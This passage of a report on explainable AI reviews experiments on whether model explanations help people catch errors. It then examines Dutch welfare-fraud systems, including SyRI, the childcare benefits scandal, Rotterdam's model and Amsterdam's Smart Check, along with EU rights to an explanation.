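An explanation cannot add facts that the file lacks, so an official who uses one to catch a mistake must contribute something too. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish between how a model sorts cases, how the cases should be sorted, and the model's errors, where the two differ. An explanation derived only from the model can help people understand how it sorts cases. But the researchers prove that once people can see the prediction, such an explanation can't help them find the right answer or spot an error unless they know something about the task themselves. The proof assumes that the prediction is the best answer the model can give, so a person without that knowledge can do no better than follow it.

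Their example is an alien who has to sort news articles by topic but does not understand human language. If the software highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this string of symbols with sport, but it cannot tell whether the article is really about sport.

A human reader can ask whether the information highlighted by an explanation should matter at all, and whether it supports the prediction. If a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend because of a good education, the reader may suspect an error, since education usually goes with less reoffending. These checks depend on what the reader knows. In one set of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a useful clue to which reviews were fake. The fake reviews were about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay seldom mention details such as the street. A reader who didn't know this might think the word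 irrelevant to honesty and reject a prediction that relied on it.

In an experiment, Chen and colleagues disguised the task so that some participants could not use what they knew, and these participants agreed with the model's predictions more often. Participants also agreed more when the explanation matched their intuitions, which helps only if the intuitions are right. As one remedy, Chen and colleagues suggest adding information from outside the case, for example that the model is right 90 percent of the time when it relies on "Chicago".

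### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that for a single decision, an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the recommendation. Suppose someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the AI answers Ulm. If it highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights the praise, the reader still has to read the rest of the review to verify the label.

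Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did as well when they saw just the AI's recommendation and confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known. The five successes also all come from mazes, trivia and other questions with a definite answer, which may be easier to explain for other reasons.

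The permit official can check "The payslip on page 31 shows €1,800 for March, and the minimum is €2,000" in a minute, but has no way to check "income added 0.30". Confirming that something does not exist can take longer. One route that crosses no walls proves that a maze has a way out, but a route that crosses a wall does not prove that there is none. Similarly, one payslip can confirm a low income, but the official has to go through all the exemptions to confirm that none applies.

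If the page reference leads to the right payslip, it hardly matters for this decision whether the model used that page. Fok and Weld therefore consider verification more important than fidelity for a single decision, though an auditor would still need fidelity. A faithful explanation can expose a bad reason, as when software that diagnoses lung cancer highlights a spot outside the lung. But the diagnosis may still be right, so the doctor has to start again from the scan.

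### How much an explanation could add

An explanation can also fail to help because people were already using the available information well. Guo and colleagues measure the room for improvement by calculating the score of an ideal user who knows exactly how the information relates to the truth. The calculation needs a list of possible states of the world, a list of actions, and a score for each combination.

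In their example, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if it finds the disease and 0 if the patient is healthy. Not performing one scores 0.5 whether or not the patient has the disease. The patient numbers below are invented.

Suppose 40 percent of patients have the disease. Without information about individuals, doing a biopsy on every patient would score 0.40 on average and doing none would score 0.50, so the ideal user does none. Suppose the files then divide the patients into two halves, with the disease present in 70 percent of the first half and 10 percent of the second. The ideal user does biopsies only on the first half, scoring 0.70 there and 0.50 on the rest, for an average of 0.60. The difference of 0.10 is what someone could gain by using the files perfectly instead of ignoring them.

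Real doctors use the files. Suppose that without an explanation they choose half of the patients for a biopsy, and 60 percent of these have the disease. The doctors then score 0.60 on this half and 0.50 on the other, or 0.55 on average, so an explanation can add at most 0.05. Strictly, the method uses the score of an ideal user who sees only the doctors' decisions, but that score is the same here. The last step is an experiment in which some doctors get the explanation. If it raises their score to 0.57, they have gained two fifths of the possible improvement.

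Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier studies. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of what an ideal user could gain from the text. Highlighting the words that LIME considered important raised their accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other study, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive. The explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Researchers could have predicted this from a pilot without any explanations.

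For fake reviews, highlighting random words also raised accuracy, by 7 points, so most of the benefit probably came from people following a much more accurate AI more often rather than from which words were highlighted.

The two theories disagree about whether explanations must be verifiable to be useful. Guo and colleagues argue that they need not be, because a signal can help without revealing the answer. For instance, a warning that the model is unreliable can lead people to use their own information more. This is right in principle, but the fake-review results are weak evidence for it, since random highlights worked nearly as well as real ones.

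### Harder tasks and cheaper checks

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance when checking takes much less work than doing the task, and make little difference when the two take similar work. This could explain the null result for beer and book reviews, since reading a short review takes barely longer than reading its highlights.

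Five online experiments tested the idea with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI was right 80 percent of the time, and people in pilot tests were right 83.5 percent of the time without it. The explanation was a highlighted path, which ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. On small and medium mazes, the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall.

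The researchers also varied how hard it was to check the AI's answers. Written directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

These results are good evidence that effort matters, but the researchers built the explanations so that every error was visible. In practice, software cannot flag a payslip as out of date when the applicant has changed jobs since it was issued.

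Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, found a large benefit in a real job. Workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 assessments of whether products had defects. Those who saw a heat map with the AI's advice had a median error rate one-fifth that of those who saw only the advice. Explanations also helped radiologists inspect medical images in a second experiment. The effect in the factory is much larger than the small average gain in Haag's meta-analysis, and both theories suggest why. A heat map shows workers where to look, and they know what a defect looks like. It presumably helps less when the AI overlooks a defect, because the worker then has to search the whole product.

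Written reasons can also help if the reader has everything needed to check them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave each of 80 people ten logic questions from the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that answered six of them correctly.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct overall | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers |
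|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| A language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

With the language model's explanations, people accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. In the Wuhan experiment, similar explanations did harm when the AI was wrong. This difference may be because a logic question contains all the information needed to test an argument, whereas the Wuhan students needed medical knowledge they might not have had. But each group had only 20 people, and even the best group corrected no more than half of the AI's errors.

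The same researchers found no such benefit for visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. Among 100 participants, adding explanations or probabilities to the AI's answer did not significantly improve accuracy. People shown a language model's reasons corrected the fewest wrong answers, 16.2 percent, though the difference may be due to chance. In a smaller experiment with 27 people, explanations increased confidence but not accuracy.

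Cohen and colleagues sensibly conclude that designers should match the support to the task, but it is hard to know in advance which support suits which task. Whether people can check an explanation does not obviously predict these results, because the whole pattern was on the screen and they could have compared the reasons with it. The explanations for the puzzles also came from an older language model, so they may have been worse.

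### Making people decide first

An explanation that people could check doesn't help if they don't read it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that push people to think for themselves, for example by making them decide before they see the AI's answer. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an agency that chose its software by surveying staff might reject the version that best prevents overreliance. People who enjoy mental effort benefited most from the designs. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the designs also made people follow correct advice less often.

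People who make their own decision before seeing an AI's suggestion may still not read its explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. In 44.8 percent of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. One explanation included a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87 percent of those shown it did not follow it.

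That test came on an easy case, and the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so participants had little reason to read on. Overall, their accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 percent, about what they would have scored by always following the AI, which was right 73 percent of the time. The study suggests a weakness in deciding first. If an official and the software rely on the same outdated income figure, they will agree, and the official will probably skip the explanation.

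Skipping the check can even be rational. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe a person who gains γ from a right decision, loses β from a wrong one, and bears an effort cost of λ for working out a case independently. If *P*(AI) and *P*(H) are the chances that the AI and the person are right, it pays to accept the AI's answer when

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − λ / (γ + β).

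With γ and β both equal to 1 and λ equal to 0.2, a person who would be right 80 percent of the time should accept advice that is right only 70 percent of the time. The researchers tried to correct this with a bonus for solving cases independently, in an experiment where 180 people classified distorted images. Overreliance fell and performance improved when the bonus applied only to cases where the AI's confidence was low. When it applied to every case, some people sacrificed accuracy to earn the bonus.

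### Do decision-makers want explanations?

Pay can also give people a reason to avoid explanations. In an experiment in Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided how a private American lender would allocate real $10,000 loans. An AI had rated one borrower low-risk and another high-risk. Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 if the borrower repaid, according to Altiorem's summary of the paper.

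In *Explanations on Mute*, from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, about 80 percent of participants chose to see the risk ratings, but only about 45 percent chose to see an explanation when they could. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the ratings, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanations. The difference in avoidance nearly disappeared when the explanations contained no demographic information. These people seem to have preferred not to know that the profitable choice might depend on a borrower's race or sex, rather than just wanting to save time.

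When an explanation showed that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, and the share who treated the two borrowers equally rose by 7.4 percentage points. Their beliefs about the AI's accuracy did not account for this change. The explanation had helped them judge whether the recommendation was justified. A count of correct predictions would miss this benefit or even record it as a mistake.

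In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations even without a conflict between fairness and profit. Participants considered a loan that the AI had labelled high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years, and said how much they would pay to find out whether this gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent that time studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the label, the label was probably wrong. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6 percent. It rose, by 23.7 percent, only when the researchers guided them through the reasoning.

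The fraud official who hears about a house fire faces the same problem, and may not think to ask whether the score counts the moves that followed. An agency could show the explanation on the screen by default, but it can't make officials read it. Chan recruited members of the public online, who played for a dollar or less, so the effects among professional officials could be much larger or smaller.

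### When there is nothing agreed to check against

Most of these successes depend on the task having a right answer. Fok and Weld borrow a distinction from research on group problem-solving. On an "intellective" task, such as a mathematical puzzle, one member with the right answer can convince the others because they all accept the same rules of proof. On a "judgmental" task, nobody can demonstrate the right answer, so the group has to settle for a consensus. Fok and Weld give loan applications and predictions of reoffending as examples of judgmental tasks, but these are not fully wicked problems. Nobody can verify today that a borrower will repay, but in a few years everyone will be able to agree on whether the borrower did. People may never agree on whether the family that did not report a grandmother's gifts committed fraud.

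An explanation that cites the family's bank statement lets an official verify that the money arrived, but not that failing to disclose it was fraud. Knowledge of the task, the condition Chen and colleagues identify, does not settle whether it was fraud either.

Guo and colleagues' method can handle part of the disagreement. If people differ only over how bad a false accusation is, researchers can repeat the calculation with each side's scores and see whether an explanation would help both. The method fails at the first step if people disagree about what counts as fraud, because it needs a true state for every case.

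Even when there is no agreed answer, officials can record their own view before they see the score. These records will show where they disagree with the software and with one another, although none of these experiments tested whether that improves disputed decisions. Explanations can also inform a dispute that they cannot resolve. The loan officers who learned that race had counted against a borrower could object to that without knowing who would repay.

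## Public systems in use and the right to an explanation

When a public system is in use, the government, rather than a researcher, decides what people see, and it may show them nothing. Several Dutch systems for finding welfare fraud are good case studies because judges, auditors and journalists have examined them in unusual detail.

### SyRI

System Risk Indication (SyRI) was a legal instrument that let Dutch public bodies link their records to look for benefit and tax fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how it worked. The participating bodies first agreed on a risk model with indicators of fraud. A foundation then replaced people's names with codes, compared the combined records with the indicators, restored the names in suspicious cases and sent those cases to the Ministry of Social Affairs. The ministry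 examined them again before anyone started an investigation.

The government disclosed that SyRI could use 17 categories of data and gave a few examples of indicators, such as two people who live together but report different addresses. It kept the risk model, the algorithm and the ministry's method secret. It refused to show them even to parliament, arguing that fraudsters might learn how to avoid detection. The judges who later reviewed SyRI received no more information than the public had. Nobody was required to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or reported them. According to The Hague District Court (2020), people could ask whether a register contained a report about them, but few would think to ask about a system they had never heard of.

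In February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim, but found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to justify the intrusion. It also objected to the amount of data involved and to the risk of bias, since the government had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods.

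XAI could probably have done little to make SyRI transparent. The court found no indication that SyRI used deep learning, although the law allowed it to and de Bruijn and colleagues describe its models as black boxes. If the real indicators resembled the published examples, officials could read them as easily as one of MYCIN's rules, and they were opaque to outsiders only because the state withheld them. The worry about fraudsters is a reason not to publish every indicator, but it hardly justifies keeping them from judges.

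An explanation would have helped some people. For example, someone suspected of living with a partner could have shown that the partner had moved out. But an explanation would not have answered the complaint that the state searched for fraud mainly among the poor.

### The childcare benefits scandal

In a second Dutch case, the tax authority used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who received childcare benefits. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

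Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials who reviewed high-risk applications got no information on why the score was high, and that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch citizenship. An official who saw citizenship listed among the factors behind a score might have objected, as some of Chan's loan officers did when they learned that race had counted against a borrower. Parents also had trouble finding out what they had done wrong. A parent who learned that one receipt was missing could have sent it in.

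But the algorithm only helped choose whom to check. Much of the damage came afterwards, because the authority could reclaim a whole year's benefits over a small error, and for years the courts upheld this. Suppose a family got a letter saying that it had failed to prove €100 of its costs and therefore owed €10,000. The letter would be accurate and easy to understand, and the parents would know which fact to dispute. If they had lost the receipt, however, they would still owe the money, because explaining the unjust rule would not change it.

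### Five hazards in Rotterdam

*Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) examines a whole decision process in Rotterdam, not just the model used in it. Officials there periodically check whether people on long-term welfare are still eligible. The city used a black-box model with 315 inputs to help choose whom to check. In 2019 the model led to 22 percent of fraud investigations, and the city retired it in 2021.

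The researchers used a safety engineering method that traces how each person or machine in a process might fail to keep it safe. They found five hazards and asked what XAI could do about each, assuming its explanations were as good as possible.

| Hazard | What could go wrong in Rotterdam | What XAI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | The model learns from biased records and inappropriate inputs. | Prompt officials to reconsider the inputs, but not decide which are acceptable |
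| Misread results | Neither officials nor recipients can follow the model's reasoning. | Explain the model and individual scores |
| No notice | The city does not tell people that a model selected them. | Nothing |
| Weak complaints | Recipients struggle to argue that their selection was unfair. | Suggest changes that would lower their score |
| Poor feedback | The model keeps selecting people whom investigators have already cleared. | Nothing useful |

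Buszydlik and colleagues conclude that XAI could reasonably mitigate only two of the five problems, apparently the misread results and the weak complaints. Even there, it would have been of limited help, because some of the counterfactual explanations they generated for the Rotterdam model changed as many as 70 inputs. Advice on lowering a score has limits too. Recipients can stop missing appointments, which was one of the five most important inputs, but they can't change their age, which was the most important.

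The bias would also have been hard to find by reading explanations. It affected groups defined by several inputs at once, such as single mothers, and 315 inputs form 49,455 pairs, not counting larger combinations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the model also used information about people's clothing. An attribution could show an official that clothing affected the result, but the official would still have to decide that the model shouldn't use it.

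The proportion of two in five depends on how the researchers divided the hazards. Had they split the misread results into one hazard for officials and another for recipients, XAI would have helped with three of six. They also worked only from documents, because the city declined an interview, and nobody tested explanations on Rotterdam's staff. The case study is better described as a careful argument about a real system than as an empirical demonstration of the limits of XAI, which is what they call it. The argument is convincing where the missing step is administrative. For example, if the city does not tell people that a model selected them, they can't ask for an explanation, however good it might be.

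Rotterdam was nevertheless more open than most cities. It gave journalists the training data, the model and the code, so outsiders could show that the model was inaccurate and biased, though by then the city had stopped using it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew about these failures and tried to avoid them. When someone applies for welfare there, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant and visit the home unannounced. An investigation may delay payments the applicant urgently needs, and more than half of investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of the applications with errors, and treat groups more fairly than caseworkers did. It also expected to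 save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the values from those curves, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of inputs. An official can therefore see how much an applicant's assets or number of past addresses added to the score. These contributions are the actual numbers the model adds up, so they don't raise the doubts about fidelity that SHAP does. Smart Check had only 15 inputs. The city left out gender, nationality and age, along with proxies for them such as postcodes.

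Few public models have come closer to what Rudin recommends than Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, and few have been as open to inspection. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city immediately complied with a request for its code and documents. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests for the city to run and received only the totals. They had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own results.

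### Bias in a readable model

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, then tested it on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. The table compares 1,000 Dutch applicants with 1,000 applicants of other nationalities, based on the rates Lighthouse Reports published for the first version.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
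| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Chance of a flag for someone with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The second and fourth rows suggest that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants. In the third row, it looks unfair to Dutch applicants, because a flag against them was more likely to be wrong. Both results are possible because the two groups differed in how often their applications deserved investigation. The rates imply that about 47 percent of applications from Dutch applicants deserved it, compared with about 60 percent of those from the others.

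The city decided to equalise the second row, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. That choice is defensible, but one could also argue that a flag should be equally reliable for everyone. Showing applicants how the model calculated their scores would not settle which row to equalise.

Reducing one of these gaps doesn't have to widen another, although Lighthouse Reports says it always must. When groups differ in their true rates, an imperfect model can't be equal on every measure, but it can equalise the measures in both the third and fourth rows if it misses more errors in one group than in the other. The city would still have to decide whether that was fair.

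The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city almost closed this gap by giving more weight to training cases that went against the pattern, such as Western applicants with errors and non-Western applicants without them. But the model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than others, and the correction widened that gap.

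Officials could read every curve in the model, but they could not see its bias against non-Dutch applicants there because nationality was not an input. They found the bias by comparing outcomes for different groups, a method that would have worked just as well on a black box. When they applied the same test to caseworkers, they found roughly the opposite bias: caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

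### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The results were disappointing.

| | Tests before the pilot | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations | The city expected fewer | More |
| Finding applications worth investigating | 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers | No better than caseworkers |
| Nationality | Equal shares wrongly flagged after the correction | Dutch nationals wrongly flagged more often |
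| Gender | Men wrongly flagged more often | Women wrongly flagged 22 percent more often |

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected.

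Part of the failure has a simple cause. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of applicants. A model trained on such data gives scores that are too high for ordinary applicants. Suppose that exactly half of the training cases deserved investigation, that 7 percent of live applications did, and that the two sets were otherwise alike. Smart Check flagged applications with a score above 0.56, which corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44. The true odds for a live applicant with that score would be

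(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096,

or a probability of about 9 percent. By the threshold formula from the fraud example, investigating at 9 percent makes sense only if missing an error is about ten times as bad as a needless investigation. The city had set out to reduce needless investigations. To flag only applicants with at least an even chance of an error, it would have needed a threshold of about 0.93.

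Lighthouse Reports also think the threshold was too low and could easily have been raised. They find the reversed bias harder to explain, even with a readable model and the results by group. Chance may explain some of it. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 5 percent of all applicants, a gap of 22 percent would mean that it wrongly flagged about 44 women and 36 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. If the model wrongly flagged many more people, chance would be a less likely explanation. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. This would have helped to show whether the gap was due to chance, but it would also have exposed more applicants to a system that might be discriminating.

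The explanations of individual scores could not have prevented any of this. An official who read that several past addresses had raised an applicant's score could not have known that the threshold was wrong for everyone, or that the model wrongly flagged more women than men.

### Testing the seven strategies

de Bruijn and colleagues recommend seven strategies for governments whose algorithms people are likely to distrust. Amsterdam did not set out to follow them, but it did much of what they propose.

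| Strategy | What Amsterdam did | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the decision, not only the AI | Showed which data led to a flag, and left the final decision to an official | The city found the model's bias by comparing groups, not from these explanations |
| Negotiate the algorithm | Consulted a council that included welfare recipients | The council got some inputs removed but rejected the project |
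| Explain the process | Published an entry in a public register and gave journalists its files | City councillors heard about the pilot only in the month the city had planned to start it |
| Build institutions | Consulted privacy officials and Deloitte | All of them approved |
| Use competing algorithms | Compared the model with caseworkers, but not with an independent model | The comparison exposed the caseworkers' bias |
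| Design for values | Left out sensitive inputs, chose a definition of fairness and corrected the training data | Bias reappeared in other forms |
| Let professionals challenge the algorithm | Had an enforcement officer check each flag before a full investigation | The model was no better than caseworkers at choosing cases |

The deepest disagreement emerged in the city's talks with the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council first heard about Smart Check in late 2021 and persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and leave out age. But in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, which it considered a threat to fundamental rights and disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city continued the experiment. De Bruijn and colleagues describe a negotiated algorithm as one on which the parties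 reach a consensus, so by their definition this was a consultation. De Koning doubts that the council would have agreed to any version. If De Koning is right, negotiation could improve the model but not settle whether the city should have one.

Disputes like this make a problem wicked. The city was trying to find incorrect applications more fairly, but its critics thought it was solving the wrong problem. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected to judging people by statistics about others' past behaviour, an objection that no better explanation or bias test would have answered. Council members also wanted the city to deal with what they saw as the real problems, such as benefits that had not kept up with the cost of living.

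The institutions gave advice but apparently did not act as the countervailing power that de Bruijn and colleagues have in mind. The only body known to have opposed the pilot had no power to stop it. The politician who ended it was responding to measured results, and said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias.

Explaining the process had mixed results. De Bruijn and colleagues suggest publishing something like a medicine leaflet that lists the algorithm's risks and gives instructions for its use. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry describes Smart Check's purpose, its data and the three officials who would handle a flagged application. It lists several risk assessments but gives little detail about the risks they found. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still includes the claims that the model treats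 most groups more equally than caseworkers do and assesses applications better. The pilot contradicted the claim about better assessments and cast serious doubt on the one about equal treatment. The city had otherwise been very open about the project, but a resident who relied on the register would be misinformed.

De Bruijn and colleagues propose that people and the algorithm judge the same cases separately, so that everyone can learn from the disagreements. This would have allowed a stronger test of the professionals' role. The Pulitzer Center describes the pilot this way, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left the city with nothing to compare the model with. The register also describes an officer who checked applications after the model had flagged them. The officer could reject a bad flag but would see fewer of the applications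 the model had wrongly passed.

De Bruijn and colleagues hope the strategies will increase trust, but they largely failed to do so with the Participation Council. They did better at making the system's faults visible. Bias testing and a limited pilot showed within a few months that Smart Check did not work, while the childcare benefits scandal went on for years. De Bruijn and colleagues warn that the strategies may not produce the desired results, and the city applied several only in part, so one failure does not prove that they don't work.

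### How typical are these cases?

People know about these systems because something went wrong or because journalists investigated them. An agency whose officials use explanations to correct mistakes every week gets no news coverage. Buszydlik and colleagues found that 80 of the 674 algorithms in the Dutch register at the end of 2024 concerned social welfare, and 28 of those were for detecting fraud. The famous failures are a small and unrepresentative sample of such systems. They also come from one country and one contentious area of policy, so they are weak evidence about other software, such as programs that check building permits.

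The choice of the Netherlands could bias the findings in either direction. If Buszydlik and colleagues are right that Dutch public administration is a favourable setting for algorithms, other countries may do worse. But Dutch openness also makes failures easier to find.

Both cases also lack a comparison group. Nobody ran a black-box version of Smart Check beside the readable one, so we can't tell whether readability prevented some errors. Nor did the tax authority test whether giving officials explanations led them to accuse fewer innocent parents. An agency could test this fairly cheaply by showing explanations to a random half of its caseworkers. Smart Check does show that a model can be readable, publicly documented and tested for bias, and still flag the wrong people.

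Better evidence is starting to appear. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that there have been few independent evaluations of public systems in use, and audits one employment service using five years of real decisions. Such an audit includes the ordinary cases that are missing from evidence based on scandals. It can show whom a system disadvantages, but it can isolate the effect of explanations only if some officials received them and others did not.

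### What European law requires

As Buszydlik and colleagues point out, European law is moving towards a right to an explanation, which an agency can satisfy while still using a black-box model. The law does not require governments to use interpretable models. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, in 2021 a Dutch court became the first in Europe to recognise a right to an explanation on this basis.

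The EU Court of Justice clarified what such an explanation must contain in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

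This standard is sensible because it rules out both explanations that nobody can understand and explanations that misdescribe the calculation. The Dutch state's position over SyRI would also fail it, since even the judges could not see how the system worked.

The right mainly covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement, though, and according to Amsterdam's register, Smart Check made no such decisions. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a welfare applicant's rights might depend on how seriously officials check the model's flags.

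Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an organisation bases the decision on the system's output, even if a human made the final decision. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include many used for public benefits, credit, employment and immigration. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

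Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom (2025) still expected the whole Act to be in force in the second half of 2026. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in these areas to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements, so on a literal reading it may already apply. But it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and the rules for classifying them were also postponed, so it is safer to assume that Article 86 will apply from December 2027.

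The two rights answer the four questions about an explanation to different degrees:

| Question | GDPR, after Dun & Bradstreet Austria | Article 86 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Requires the procedure and principles actually applied | Requires the AI's role, but not a description of its calculation |
| Understanding | Requires a concise and intelligible explanation | Requires a clear and meaningful explanation |
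| Error detection | Helps people check whether the data about them are right | Helps people spot a wrong fact among the main elements of the decision |
| Justification | Lets people contest the decision, but does not require a good reason for the rule | May bring out the official's reasons, but does not require that they be good ones |

Both rights are most useful for helping people understand decisions. They rely on the person affected to detect errors, and neither provides a way to test whether officials notice mistakes. Article 86 comes closer to providing a justification because it covers the decision as well as the AI, much as de Bruijn and colleagues recommend. Even so, the family with the missing receipt could get a complete explanation under either right and still owe the €10,000, unless a court found the rule itself unlawful.

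Individual explanations would not have revealed the problems with Smart Check either, because an applicant can't see from one score how the model treats women or parents as groups. Such rights are also unlikely to win people over. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic opposition to it.

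People also need to know that a system was used before they can ask for an explanation. The AI Act requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, which would have addressed one of the hazards in Rotterdam and one of the court's objections to SyRI. That duty is among the provisions postponed to December 2027.
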